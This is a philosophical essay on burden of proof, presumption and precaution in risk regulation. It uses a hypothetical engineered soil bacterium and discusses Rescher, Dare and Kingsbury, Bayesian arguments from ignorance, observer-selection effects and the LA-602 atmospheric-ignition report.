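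The rule that crops survive new microbes is harder to test, because nearly all its successes involved microbes that nobody had engineered. The twenty engineered strains are closer to the present case, but they may not be close enough. Freeman (2019), in *Factors for Evaluating Presumptions and Presumptive Inferences*, offers a method for judging this, based partly on Rescher's account of plausibility. One lists the factors that could make a rule fail, ranks them by how plausible that failure is, and checks how many of them the rule survives. For the bacterium, the list might include the climate, the type of soil, the strain's ability to mutate and whether it feeds a crop. If the twenty strains were tried in six climates but none of them fed a crop, they are evidence that the rule holds when the climate changes, but almost no evidence about the factor that worries the critic most. Another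 twenty of the same kind would add little support, and less than a single strain that fed a crop and still died.

Rescher also prefers a specific rule to a general one when they conflict. His explanation, which the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article finds plausible, is that a claim covering more cases has more chances to be wrong. By this reasoning, "engineered strains generally die" takes priority over "crops generally survive", and "strains that feed a crop generally last" takes priority over both. But more specific rules have fewer past cases behind them, and the most specific rule, covering only this bacterium, would have none. Since Rescher holds that there are no presumptions without general rules, a technology that is new enough may have no presumption for or against it.

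Judging a rule by its performance is also a problem when its first failure could be a catastrophe. Suppose that regulators presume every new strain safe, and that this is correct 999 times in 1,000. That record would be excellent for a rule about missing people, whose estates a court can sometimes recover. But if the remaining strain destroys the world's crops, the rule was terrible. Rescher can accept this, because he judges rules by how well they serve their purpose rather than how often they are right. He points out that the presumption of innocence is a good legal rule even though most people accused of crimes probably committed them. But before the first failure, regulators who looked only at the record would see only successes.

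The reviewer raises a related objection to Rescher's view that experience can eventually confirm our rules of presumption. Rescher admits that this looks circular, since we use the same rules to interpret the experience, but he answers that the confirmation is practical and not theoretical. The reviewer replies that a belief about which rules will work in practice is as theoretical as any other. This circularity can do damage in regulation. An agency that presumes released strains are harmless may not pay anyone to look for them outside the fields. It will then receive no reports of spread and may conclude that its presumption works well.

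### Very small probabilities of catastrophe

The laboratory might admit that a catastrophe is possible but say that its probability is too small to matter. Rescher had some sympathy for such arguments. In *Dismissing Extremely Remote Possibilities* (2006), he says that people making practical decisions clearly may sometimes presume that an "effectively infinitesimal" probability is zero. His earlier book *Risk* (1983) suggests a similar view, and Shrader-Frechette (1985), in *Risk Evaluation and the Probability-Threshold Position*, cites it among the sources for the view that society may ignore risks below a certain probability.

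This presumption can change a decision. An expected-value calculation multiplies the size of each possible loss by its probability. If there is one chance in ten million that the bacterium will cause a famine that kills a billion people, the expected loss is 100 deaths. A regulator that rounds the probability down to zero counts no deaths, and would do the same even if the famine could kill everyone. The economist Talbot Page called such decisions zero-infinity dilemmas, because the probability is nearly zero and the possible loss nearly infinite. In *Keeping Score*, Page considered them the least tractable and most important risk problem in choosing between sources of energy.

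Whether a probability falls below a threshold can depend on how someone divides up the risk. Shrader-Frechette gives an example from nuclear power. American regulators put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 for each year that a reactor runs, which comes to about a 1 in 4 chance of at least one melt for 150 reactors running for 30 years. Similarly, if each release of the bacterium had an independent one-in-a-million chance of starting a worldwide spread, a regulator that considered each farm separately might approve every application. After 100,000 releases, the chance of at least one such spread would be nearly 10 percent.

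Thresholds can also depend on what the technology is for. Shrader-Frechette describes a proposal by the risk analyst David Okrent and others to limit the yearly chance of death that a technology may impose on any one person. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for essential technologies, 1 in 100,000 for beneficial ones and 1 in a million for peripheral ones. She finds this more defensible than a single threshold because it takes some account of why people might accept a risk. But a limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish a hazard that could end the human race from one that kills people separately. With a world population of eight billion, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone poses the same risk to each person as a hazard that kills 8,000 people at random every year.

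Some philosophers have looked for a way to dismiss remote risks without a numerical threshold. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith notes that people ignore small risks every day, but that attempts to build this habit into decision theory have run into several difficulties. He proposes a measure called normic risk, which depends on how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how probable it is. This resembles Rescher's presumption for the normal course of things and has a similar weakness here, since people disagree about what would be normal for an organism that has never existed.

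Even if Rescher is right that we may sometimes treat a tiny probability as zero, the laboratory can't use this presumption to avoid arguing about how small the probability is. The presumption applies only once the laboratory has shown that the probability is tiny. People who gave each of the critic's five steps one chance in ten arrived at an overall probability of 1 in 100,000, which is small but hardly infinitesimal, and others put it much higher.

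### Choosing the initiator

In the eight moves, the laboratory had the initiating burden because it had applied for a permit. Suppose instead that the bacterium is already on sale and the critic petitions for a ban. The critic now has to establish that the bacterium is dangerous, and the laboratory only has to reply that, for all the critic has shown, a mutated strain would die as well. If both sides produce the same evidence as before and the regulator then closes the hearing, the critic loses and the bacterium stays on sale, even though the regulator refused the permit on that evidence.

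The maxim that whoever asserts must prove is not enough to choose between them, because both sides are asserting something. Bodlović finds that people have read the maxim in three ways that burden only one side. The burden may fall on the party that speaks first, the party that challenges what most people accept, or the party that makes a positive claim.

Who speaks first is often an accident, as Gary Cronkhite's version of the rule showed. In *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (2002), Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser observe that speaking first sometimes even shifts the burden to the other side, and that this is not always legitimate. If a laboratory announces that its bacterium is safe, for example, reporters may ask the critic to prove otherwise.

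Placing the burden of proof on whoever challenges accepted opinion fits well with Rescher's presumption for the usual course of things, but it can favor either side, as Whately's presumptions did. Most people might accept both that soil bacteria are harmless and that nobody should release an organism without testing it.

The idea behind placing the burden on the positive claim is that it is hard, or even impossible, to prove that something does *not* exist or will not happen. This would favour the laboratory, which claims that the bacterium will not spread. Bodlović cites several philosophers who deny that negative claims are generally impossible to prove. The laboratory can also reword its claim positively by saying that the bacterium will die in the field. Rewording a claim does not make it easier or harder to support, so the wording should not decide who has the burden.

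Other principles depend on facts about the parties. In one of Bodlović's examples, David tells Luke that it is Luke's turn to buy the drinks, and Luke disagrees. David started the dispute, but Luke has the receipt for the last round, so he can settle it fastest by producing it. In another example, David wants to buy Luke's car. Luke knows its condition best, but he wants to sell it, so it may be better for David to investigate. The laboratory resembles Luke in both examples because it has the organism and wants to sell it, so the first principle puts the burden on the laboratory and the second relieves it. A regulator could get some of the benefit of both by making the laboratory hand over the strain and having someone else test it.

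Van Eemeren and Houtlosser would give both parties an initiating burden, since each has a standpoint to defend. This is probably right for someone who only wants to know what to believe, but a regulator must still grant or refuse a permit even if neither party meets its burden.

Rescher allows the parties in a formal disputation to agree on what they will presume. The laboratory and the critic have little reason to agree, since each knows that the proponent will probably lose. A regulator could impose a rule on them, which would also meet Sidgwick's complaint that such rules need an authority behind them. But the regulator would first have to choose the rule.

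The best guidance Rescher gives on who should be the initiator comes from extending his test for presumptions to that choice. A regulator would compare a rule that makes laboratories prove safety with one that makes critics prove danger, and adopt whichever served its purpose better across all the technologies it expected to judge. It would need to know how often each rule would let a harmful strain through or keep a useful one out, and how much each kind of error would matter. Rescher's theory of disputation does not supply those judgements. A regulator that mainly feared famine could make the critic the initiator, one that mainly feared losing the world's crops could choose the laboratory, and both could then follow his rules about who owes a reply.

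## Whether safety questions justify an uneven burden

A regulator deciding which side must prove its case could start by asking what the argument is for. Dare and Kingsbury build a general test on this question in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008). In their view, people who only want to know the truth normally have an equal duty to give each other reasons. An uneven burden is legitimate when they care more about something else, such as avoiding one kind of mistake, or when the unevenness itself helps them find the truth. On this test, the laboratory and the critic might share the burden equally while they discuss what the bacterium will do, but not once the laboratory asks to release it.

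### When only the truth matters

Dare and Kingsbury object to philosophers' common habit of assuming that only one side in a dispute has the burden of proof. In a dialogue by George Berkeley, Hylas admits that he has no good reason to believe in matter, but resolves to go on believing in it until someone gives him good reasons to stop. His opponent, Philonous, answers that whoever makes the positive claim should prove it. Each assumes that only the other has the burden. But if Hylas holds his own belief to a lower standard than its rivals, he is likely to keep it even if it is false.

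The habit may come from treating debating contests and trials as models for all argument. The Auckland Debating Association tells its adjudicators that an argument, however weak, stands until the other team rebuts it, and that they cannot penalise an error unless the other team points it out. These rules are sensible for comparing two teams' skill, but not for assessing whether a bacterium is safe. If the laboratory misread its soil survey, the critic's failure to notice would not make the strain any safer.

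Courts care about the facts, but Dare and Kingsbury argue that courts care more about protecting rights. New Zealand police once found marijuana in the pocket of Chris Fowlie, who led a campaign to reform the marijuana laws. The judge ruled the search unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge. A court that wanted only the truth could have used the evidence and recommended separate proceedings against the police.

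Some lawyers reply that a contest between two partisans is a good way to find the truth. Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest engine ever invented for discovering the truth". Dare and Kingsbury answer that many great cross-examiners are famous for casting doubt on truthful witnesses. A regulator that heard only from the laboratory and the critic might likewise side with the better advocate even when that advocate was wrong, so it would do well to employ its own scientists.

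### The borrowed ladder

The main safety example is about a man called Tim, whose upstairs gutters fill with leaves every year. He hires a handyman to clear them, but the handyman's ladder is too short. Tim offers his own and says that it is safe. Dare and Kingsbury think that Tim has the burden of proof, though not because he was the one who asserted something. If the handyman wrongly trusts the ladder, he may fall, and if he wrongly distrusts it, the leaves stay where they are. "Better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls", they write. They justify the precautionary principle in the same way. (The name covers a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved it.)

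Aijaz and colleagues explain the ladder case by what they call an expected utility imbalance. If nobody has good reason to think either that the ladder is safe or that it is unsafe, staying on the ground is still the more rational choice, because clean gutters are worth less than avoiding a fall. They contrast this with a traveller who is late for an appointment and reaches an unexpected fork in the road. A wrong turn is equally bad in either direction, so there is no imbalance, and evidence for going left has to meet the same standard as evidence for going right.

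Aijaz and colleagues conclude that anyone who takes the ladder to be safe has an attitudinal burden, and that anyone who takes it to be unsafe has none. But someone who became convinced, without evidence, that a sound ladder was about to collapse would also be making a mistake. Leaving the ladder alone, however, needs no evidence. Aijaz and colleagues seem to agree, since they add in a note that someone who declines to climb can stay agnostic about whether the ladder is safe.

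Tim owes the handyman an assurance because the handyman is the one who might fall. If Tim climbed the ladder himself, a fall would be just as bad and he would need just as much evidence to climb it sensibly, but he would not have to show that evidence to anybody. The size of the possible harm therefore does not fully explain the obligation. The laboratory is in a similar position because it proposes to risk other people's crops. Its case is in one way worse than Tim's, since the handyman can look at the ladder and refuse to climb it, while farmers in other countries cannot refuse a bacterium that arrives in the soil.

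The bacterium also differs from the ladder in a way that helps the laboratory's case. Leaving the gutters uncleaned does little harm, so the cautious choice is obvious. The same is true of refusing the permit if farmers would only have to buy fertiliser for another year. During a famine, however, a refusal could lead to deaths as well, and the regulator could no longer decide simply by erring on the side of caution. There may still be an imbalance, but to find its direction the regulator would have to compare how bad and how probable each error is.

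### The dispute over ulcers

Dare and Kingsbury also discuss a medical dispute in which the same people seem to have been too demanding about the truth but perhaps reasonably cautious about safety. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and they prescribed bland food, antacids and later drugs that reduce acid. In 1983, the Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report a link between ulcers and a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. Marshall submitted a study to that year's meeting of the Australian Gastroenterology Society in which every participant with a duodenal ulcer had the bacterium. The society rejected eight of the 67 submissions, including his. Marshall also swallowed the bacterium to give himself gastritis. A double-blind trial in 1988 clearly demonstrated the bacterium's role, but the U.S. National Institutes of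 Health did not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994.

Dare and Kingsbury think that gastroenterologists put too heavy a burden on the new theory by treating the acid theory as a default that only overwhelming evidence could overturn. In their view, new and established theories have to meet the same standard, but supporters of an established theory have less work left because they can point to evidence that others gathered long ago. Many scientists would say that new theories ought to have the heavier burden, but Dare and Kingsbury reply that this confuses the standard with the work left to meet it. In the same way, the laboratory has less work to do because twenty earlier strains died in soil, but it still has to pass the same test.

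But doctors had another reason to hesitate. According to a critic whom Dare and Kingsbury quote, several weeks of treatment with strong acid-reducing drugs healed about 95 percent of ulcers, with few side effects. The first antibiotic widely used against the bacterium had side effects, some of which resembled the symptoms of the disease. Dare and Kingsbury therefore allow that it may have been legitimate to ask for more evidence for the new theory, and that real cases may not divide as neatly as their model suggests.

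They may be conceding more than they need to, because the case involves several decisions and safety bears on only some of them. The side effects were a reason to be careful about prescribing antibiotics, though the healing rate makes the older drugs look a little better than they were, since ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking them. But the side effects were no reason to keep Marshall's study out of a meeting, where it could not hurt a patient, and they did not make it any less likely that the bacterium causes ulcers. A gastroenterologist could have believed Marshall in 1984 and gone on prescribing the old drugs until somebody had tested antibiotics.

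### Uneven burdens that help to find the truth

An uneven burden sometimes makes the truth easier to find. Bodlović's example of Luke's car suggested this, and Dare and Kingsbury explain the legal rule of *caveat emptor* ("let the buyer beware") in the same way. The rule leaves used-car buyers to discover faults because sellers have a motive to hide them. A state could try to enforce full disclosure in every small sale, but that would be expensive.

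Income tax works the other way round. Taxpayers must prove what they earned, even though they have an obvious motive to understate it. New Zealand's official guidelines justify this on the grounds that taxpayers know the facts and control the records. Some safety statutes place the burden of proof on manufacturers for a similar reason.

So one rule puts the burden of proof on the party with a motive to find out, and the other puts it on the party that has the information. Dare and Kingsbury say that each rule helps to reveal the truth in its own setting, but they say little about why the settings differ. Part of the reason is probably that silence has different consequences in each. If a taxpayer shows no records, the tax collector's own assessment stands, and it may be high, whereas a car seller who says nothing may still find a buyer. Burdening the informed party therefore works best when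 the default action leaves a silent party worse off. A regulator has the same advantage as the tax collector if it refuses a permit to any laboratory that submits no data.

This problem has no complete solution, because a laboratory can also choose what to disclose. A laboratory that ran ten greenhouse trials could submit only the nine in which the strain died. The regulator could prevent some of this by requiring laboratories to register every trial before it starts.

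One might object that considering less evidence sometimes helps people find the truth. In the 1970s, orchestras began auditioning candidates behind a screen so that judges could not tell whether they were men or women. Women made up 5 percent of the players in the top five American orchestras in 1970 and 25 percent in 1990, and the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse attribute between 30 and 55 percent of the rise in women's share of new hires to the screens. Dare and Kingsbury accept the example but point out that a screen hides the same information about every candidate, so the example does not support giving less weight to the evidence on one side.

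### Who should speak when both sides want the truth

Aijaz and colleagues think Dare and Kingsbury are right about attitudinal burdens but wrong about dialectical ones. People who only want the truth should fit their credence to the evidence, which means applying the same standard to a claim and its denial. But because their time is limited, they also need a way to decide who should produce evidence next, and that burden often falls more heavily on one side.

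Suppose the traveller at the fork finds good evidence that the appointment is to the left. Evidence for going right still has to meet the same standard. But a companion who wants to go right should now explain why the two travellers ought to reopen the question, since otherwise they would stand at the fork all day. Aijaz and colleagues doubt that a slight advantage for one side is enough to create this inertia. If the evidence only just favours the left, the travellers should be equally interested in new evidence for either road.

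Their other examples depend on what someone asserts and who can check it. If a stranger says his name is Chris, nobody should ask for proof without a reason. If someone says the Crimean War was faked, others can ask for a reason before they look into it, partly because the theory may be impossible to refute. Its defenders can always say that somebody faked the documents too. If one person has evidence that others could inspect, as the taxpayer does, it is usually quickest for that person to produce it.

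Under this scheme, both sides would have a burden at the start of a hearing on the bacterium. The critic would have to explain why the prediction of worldwide crop loss deserves attention, because it sounds outrageous to most people. The laboratory would have to provide the data, because it has the strain and the trial records. The critic's burden need not be heavy. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that a person who makes an outrageous claim may be able to even up the burden just by explaining that it came from an expert. A critic who describes how the bacterium could spread, and cites a related microbe that did, has surely done at least as much.

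They also allow exceptions. People are quick to believe sensational rumours, so rebutting one at once can be more efficient than waiting for whoever spread it to offer evidence. If farmers were already ploughing up their fields because of a story that the strain had escaped, the regulator should sample the soil.

This narrows the disagreement with Dare and Kingsbury but doesn't fully remove it. They accept that a burden may pass between the parties as a discussion proceeds, and hold that an uneven burden is legitimate at any step only if it helps the discussion reach its aim. Aijaz and colleagues could agree, but they think uneven burdens meet this condition far more often, because saving time nearly always helps.

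### Whether some claims need no support

In *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, Rhode (2017) considers whether a speaker may ever refuse to support a claim that someone has questioned. Under what Rhode calls dialogical egalitarianism, the speaker must always either support the claim or withdraw it. Under dialogical foundationalism, some claims are privileged, and a speaker need not defend them until the questioner has given some support for the opposite. "The sky is blue by day" might be one. If "engineered soil bacteria are harmless" were another, a critic would have to give some reason to think the bacteria are harmful before the laboratory had to defend the claim.

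Rhode finds no convincing argument of principle for either view. Foundationalists can raise Rescher's problem of the critic who never stops asking for reasons, but nobody has to give up a belief because they can't satisfy such a critic. Foundationalists can also say that it is absurd to demand support for obvious truths, but egalitarians deny that. Finally, foundationalists can argue that people sometimes have to act before the evidence is complete, as criminal courts do. Rhode accepts this for courts but not for philosophy, where hardly anything urgent depends on the answer.

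Rhode asks which view better serves philosophers' aims, and classified 110 articles, five from each of 22 leading journals, by type of dialogue. In 105 of them the aim was to persuade an opponent. Three were inquiries that tried to prove or disprove a hypothesis, and two were deliberations about what to do. An opponent who has already questioned a claim might be persuaded by support for it, but won't be persuaded by being told that it needs none. Philosophers who want to persuade should therefore behave as egalitarians.

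The classification depends on one person's judgement, although rechecking a fifth of the sample changed nothing. It also doesn't fit well with Dare and Kingsbury's assumption that philosophy aims at truth. Rhode reaches much the same rule for philosophers without making that assumption, which gives the rule more support.

The practical argument does not apply very well to the bacterium. It assumes that the speaker wants to convince the person who raised the doubt. In public disputes, the laboratory and the critic may have given up on each other and be trying to convince voters or farmers, some of whom may be impressed to hear that the other side has proved nothing. The argument also applies only to persuasion. Rhode says it does not cover deliberation about what to do, and doubts that deliberation involves any burden of proof. Permit hearings are largely deliberation and, unlike philosophy,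 are often urgent.

### Proceeding as if something were so

In 1983 the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit published an account of presumption meant for decisions of this kind. *Presumptions in argument* (Godden, 2011) sets out her scheme, in which a presumption rule has the form "P raises the presumption that Q". Anyone who establishes P may then treat Q as true to settle the practical question, but the rule "neither requires nor entitles one to believe" that Q is true.

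A regulator might adopt the rule that if a strain feeds a crop and nobody has grown it outdoors, there is a presumption that it would spread. Godden lists four ways to defeat a presumption. The laboratory could show that someone has grown the strain outdoors, attack the rule, argue that the rule does not fit this case, or produce evidence that the strain would not spread. For the last, Godden and his co-author Douglas Walton had proposed a low standard, under which a presumption fails as soon as there is evidence against it.

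That standard looks too low for a possible catastrophe, since one week of encouraging greenhouse results would remove the presumption. But they think how easily a presumption can be rebutted should depend on the reasons for it, so they could accept a presumption here that is harder to rebut.

According to Godden and Walton, presumptions can have epistemic, moral or procedural grounds. Polish law provides an example of epistemic grounds. It shortens the usual waiting period before a missing person is presumed dead to five years if the person was 65, and to six months after an air or sea disaster (Lewiński 2017, *Argumentation Theory Without Presumptions*). The shorter periods make sense because death is more probable in those cases. The presumption of innocence rests largely on the moral view that punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one.

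Napoleon's Civil Code offers a good example of a presumption that serves a procedural purpose. When two people died in the same disaster, the law presumed that the older had outlived the younger if both were under fifteen, and that the younger had outlived the older if both were over sixty. Older children and younger pensioners may be slightly more likely to survive, but that is not why the law needed a rule. American jurists who discussed the problem in the 1930s agreed that they wanted a way to dispose of the victims' property.

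A presumption alone never entitles anyone to believe a claim, but the evidence behind it sometimes does. If a regulator's reason for presuming that the strain would spread is that most strains of that type have spread, farmers who hear about the presumption have some reason to expect the strain to spread. They have no such reason if the regulator presumes it only because a spread would be terrible, or because the office needs a rule for incomplete applications.

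Lewiński suspects that theorists of argument could do without the concept of presumption, because presumptions seem to reduce to more basic things, such as general rules of inference and conclusions people have already accepted. The word, at least, may well be unnecessary. A regulator could say "we do not permit untested strains that feed crops, because a spread would be terrible" without mentioning a presumption, and the laboratory would know better what it had to answer.

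### Rules borrowed from the law

Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, is more pessimistic about finding rules for the burden of proof. He thinks philosophers need some such rules to resolve many of their classic disputes, and that the law might seem to offer a model. But he argues that rules based on the form of a claim, on degree of belief and on consequences all fail to help.

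All three have some appeal in the bacterium dispute. A rule about form might put the burden on the positive claim, but either side could again avoid it by rewording their claims. A rule about degree of belief might put the burden on whichever claim is initially less credible. But the laboratory and the critic disagree about which one that is, so they would have to settle much of their dispute before they could apply the rule.

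A rule based on consequences would put the burden of proof on whichever claim would do more harm if people relied on it and it was false. It is hard to see how this rule would apply to a dispute about whether matter exists. It does settle who bears the burden in the case of Tim's ladder, and it would do so for the bacterium if people could agree on the harms. So even if Sinnott-Armstrong is right that consequences do not help philosophers, a regulator could still use them, because the regulator's decision will have consequences whichever way it goes.

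### Acting as if the bacterium is dangerous

Just as Anne could act as if it would rain without believing it, someone can act as if the bacterium is dangerous while believing it is probably safe. Aijaz and colleagues describe a version of the ladder example in which an insurer lets a man climb only if the ladder passes a particular test. If nobody performs the test, he should stay on the ground, even though he may rationally believe the ladder would hold him. The same goes for the regulator who forbade the release on a credence of one in a hundred.

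But "as if it is dangerous" is too broad. A regulator certain that the strain would destroy the world's crops would do far more than refuse a permit. It would have the laboratory burn its cultures, and it would tell governments to start storing grain. Few people would want all that done on a credence of one in a hundred, even if they thought the refusal was obviously right. It makes more sense to treat the danger as real for one decision at a time, and Ullmann-Margalit's rule is already limited in this way because it covers only the practical question at hand. A regulator with that credence could refuse a release, allow work in a sealed greenhouse, and tell farmers to plan next year's planting as usual. These responses differ because a mistake would be more serious in some cases than in others.

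The officials may forget what they originally meant. After ten years of refusals, a new employee might reasonably assume that someone had found the strain harmful. It would help if the regulator recorded that it refused the permit because the strain was untested, not because it was dangerous.

### Where the facts and the safety judgement mix

Even so, a dispute about risk does not divide cleanly into a part about truth and a part about safety, partly because calling something "safe" involves judging how much risk is acceptable. Dare and Kingsbury treat the safety of the ladder as a question of fact. How often such ladders break is a fact, but if they break once in 100,000 climbs, someone still has to decide whether that is good enough, and the decision may be different for clearing leaves and for getting a child out of a burning house. The laboratory and the critic could likewise agree on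 every probability and still disagree about whether the bacterium is safe. They would do better to argue about whether the strain survives a winter in ordinary soil, and let the regulator decide how much survival is acceptable.

Concern for safety can also affect how people describe the evidence. Suppose a biologist puts the strain into 200 pots of soil. After a week, 190 pots show no trace of it, two contain living bacteria, and eight contain faint traces that could be living or dead cells. Counting the eight as living gives a survival rate of 5 percent, and counting them as dead gives 1 percent. A careful biologist may report 5 percent to be on the safe side. If the regulator then adds its own safety margin, the decision will be more cautious than anyone intended, which could lead to deaths during a famine. The biologist can avoid this by reporting all three pot counts.

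Other choices are harder to leave to the regulator, because someone has to make them before there are any results. With a fixed budget, the laboratory might be able to watch a thousand pots for a week or fifty pots for a year. The larger trial is better at detecting survival that is rare but appears quickly, and the longer one is better at detecting a strain that nearly dies out and then recovers. The choice depends partly on which of these would do more harm in the field, so a judgement about safety helps determine what evidence is collected. That judgement should not affect what anyone concludes from the results. If the strain is gone from all fifty pots after a year, that is the same evidence about survival whether people were worried about famine or about losing the world's crops.

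## What a lack of evidence shows, and what it takes to show safety

If a greenhouse trial finds no living bacteria, the laboratory will want to count this as evidence that its strain is safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the trial was to find the bacteria if they had survived. We can quantify this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a degree of belief given new evidence.

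### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose the regulator begins with a credence of 10 percent that the strain would spread beyond the fields. (This is its prior, and people disagree about where priors should come from.) The trial raises an alarm for 80 percent of strains that would spread. It also raises one for 5 percent of strains that would not, perhaps because stray bacteria get into the pots. Out of 1,000 strains like this one, 100 would spread, and the trial would miss 20 of them. The other 900 are harmless, and 855 of those would get a clean result. So 20 of the 875 strains with a clean result would spread, and the regulator's credence should fall to about 2.3 percent:

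P(spreads | clean) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

If the trial caught only 10 percent of the strains that spread, it would miss 90 of the 100. Then 90 of the 945 strains that tested clean would spread, and the credence would fall only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent. The laboratory could truthfully announce "no evidence of spread" after either trial. It could also do so if nobody had run a trial, in which case the credence should stay at 10 percent.

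It would take about 29 clean results from the weak trial to lower the credence as far as one clean result from the good trial, provided each run had an independent chance of catching the danger. If the strain spreads only in hot weather and the greenhouse is cool, every run will miss it for the same reason.

The regulator would usually learn more from an alarm than from a clean result. After an alarm from the good trial, its credence would rise from 10 percent to 64 percent. That is still far from certainty, because more than a third of all alarms would be false alarms from the many harmless strains.

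### Hahn and Oaksford's experiments

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford use Bayes' rule to explain why some arguments from ignorance are convincing and others are silly. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" can be a good argument, while "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a bad one. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, hold that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. On their view, the strength of an argument from ignorance depends on the prior and the quality of the search, not on its wording.

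They also tested whether ordinary people reason this way. In their first experiment, people responded to the amount of evidence (one study or fifty) and to how strongly a character in the dialogue already believed the conclusion. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, then gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues in which one speaker tried to convince another. The dialogues covered four topics, including cloning and the privatisation of public transport, and participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a street interview, averaged 3.21. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The average was 4.47 when the listener was already "fairly convinced"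 and 4.32 otherwise.

All three differences were in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but only the first was large. The negative versions are also not ideal for studying silence. In one, a source argued that privatisation was not beneficial, which is different from searching for benefits and finding none.

In the second experiment, Hahn and colleagues gave 72 undergraduates arguments based on a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and newspaper archives. Some had the same form as the ghost argument, inferring that something was true because the record did not contradict it. These averaged 3.36 out of 10, which is low but clearly above zero. In the library case they averaged 6.16, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary negative argument that a book was absent because the catalogue did not list it. Hahn and colleagues suggest this is because some records are more complete than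 others. They give the example of a colleague who has not said that he will miss the staff picnic. If nobody has replied to the invitation, the organiser can infer nothing from this, but if everyone has replied, the organiser can infer that he is coming.

*Rational argument, rational inference*, a later review, describes a stricter test by Adam Harris and others. Participants judged arguments that a policy was bad because Hitler had adopted it, then estimated what share of good and bad policies he had been responsible for. Bayes' rule, applied to these estimates, predicted 92 percent of the variation in their judgments between topics, though there were only five topics, so this is less impressive than it sounds. The reason to follow Bayes' rule is mathematical, and the experiments can only show that people roughly do follow it.

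Hahn and colleagues conclude that "shifting the burden of proof" is only a label for arguments we have already found weak on other grounds, and does not explain why they are weak. A critic who accuses the laboratory of shifting the burden would therefore do better to say what the trial could have missed. Hahn and Oaksford have also complained of a "hasty transference" of the burden of proof from law to everyday argument. *Burdens of persuasion and proof in everyday argumentation* defends the transfer, arguing that nobody can tell whether an argument is relevant or fallacious without knowing what each side set out to prove.

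Hahn and Oaksford are right about belief. A regulator estimating the probability of a spread needs the trial's error rates, and asking who had to prove what doesn't help. But Bayes' rule gives only the probability, 2.3 percent. The regulator can't use the rule alone to decide whether that is low enough to grant a permit, or who should pay for a better trial.

### Disasters that would leave no observers

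Life on Earth has lasted for nearly four billion years, so it is tempting to conclude that events that destroy planets must be very rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, explain why this does not follow. Imagine a dangerous universe in which only ten of a million Earth-like planets last long enough for anyone to ask the question, and a safe universe in which all million do. People on the ten lucky planets will look back on an unbroken record of survival, exactly like people in the safe universe. The record therefore can't tell them which universe they are in. (Some philosophers would object that a person is more likely to exist at all in the universe with more survivors.)

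Humanity's survival so far can't show that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because nobody would be left to observe one on Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. To get around it, they look for disasters that would have left someone alive to notice. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes or lumps of exotic matter, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. If something often destroyed such bodies, astronomers would probably have seen the results.

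This evidence does not cover one kind of disaster. Physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, and that a violent enough disturbance could start a bubble of lower-energy space. The bubble would destroy everything in its path, and nobody could see it coming because it would grow at the speed of light. Tegmark and Bostrom estimate the risk from the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is later than many habitable planets formed. They argue that if such bubbles were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble had had much time to arrive. They conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that catastrophes of this kind strike any given place less than about once in a billion years. Assuming that natural collisions would set off such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as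 particle accelerators would, they put the yearly risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion, which they call "reassuringly small".

The physicist Adrian Kent disputes almost every step of this argument. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he points out that if planets are destroyed at a constant rate, one that formed late is as likely to survive its first five billion years as one that formed early, so we could not infer the rate from when the Earth formed. The argument works only if a catastrophe can ruin a place before a planet forms there, which an asteroid or a passing black hole would not do. This seems right, but it weakens the argument less than Kent suggests. A bubble of lower-energy space would ruin the place beforehand, and Tegmark and Bostrom need the argument most for that case.

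Kent's objection to the factor of 1,000 is harder to answer. He says the physicists who compared natural collisions with accelerators showed only a factor of ten under sufficiently pessimistic assumptions. Those assumptions are unlikely, but nobody has shown that their probability is much lower than one in a trillion.

Tegmark and Bostrom exclude dangers that only technology can create, such as engineered microorganisms. Observer selection is a smaller problem for the bacterium, since people would probably survive a worldwide crop failure long enough to record it.

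### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb wondered whether its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion heated the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread around the world. According to Science Musings (1992), Robert Oppenheimer discussed this with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, and asked Hans Bethe and others to check how hot nitrogen must be to ignite and how quickly the fireball would cool. They found the atmosphere would not burn. Edward Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the problem at Los Alamos. Their report with Cloyd Marvin, LA-602, is dated April 1946, nine months after the first test.

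LA-602 compares the energy that burning nitrogen would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. A fire goes out if it loses energy faster than it gains it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature, even if nitrogen reacted much more readily than they expected. They found it "disquieting" that the margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce such temperatures.

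They gave no probability of catastrophe, but mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, nevertheless considers the refutation fairly definitive.

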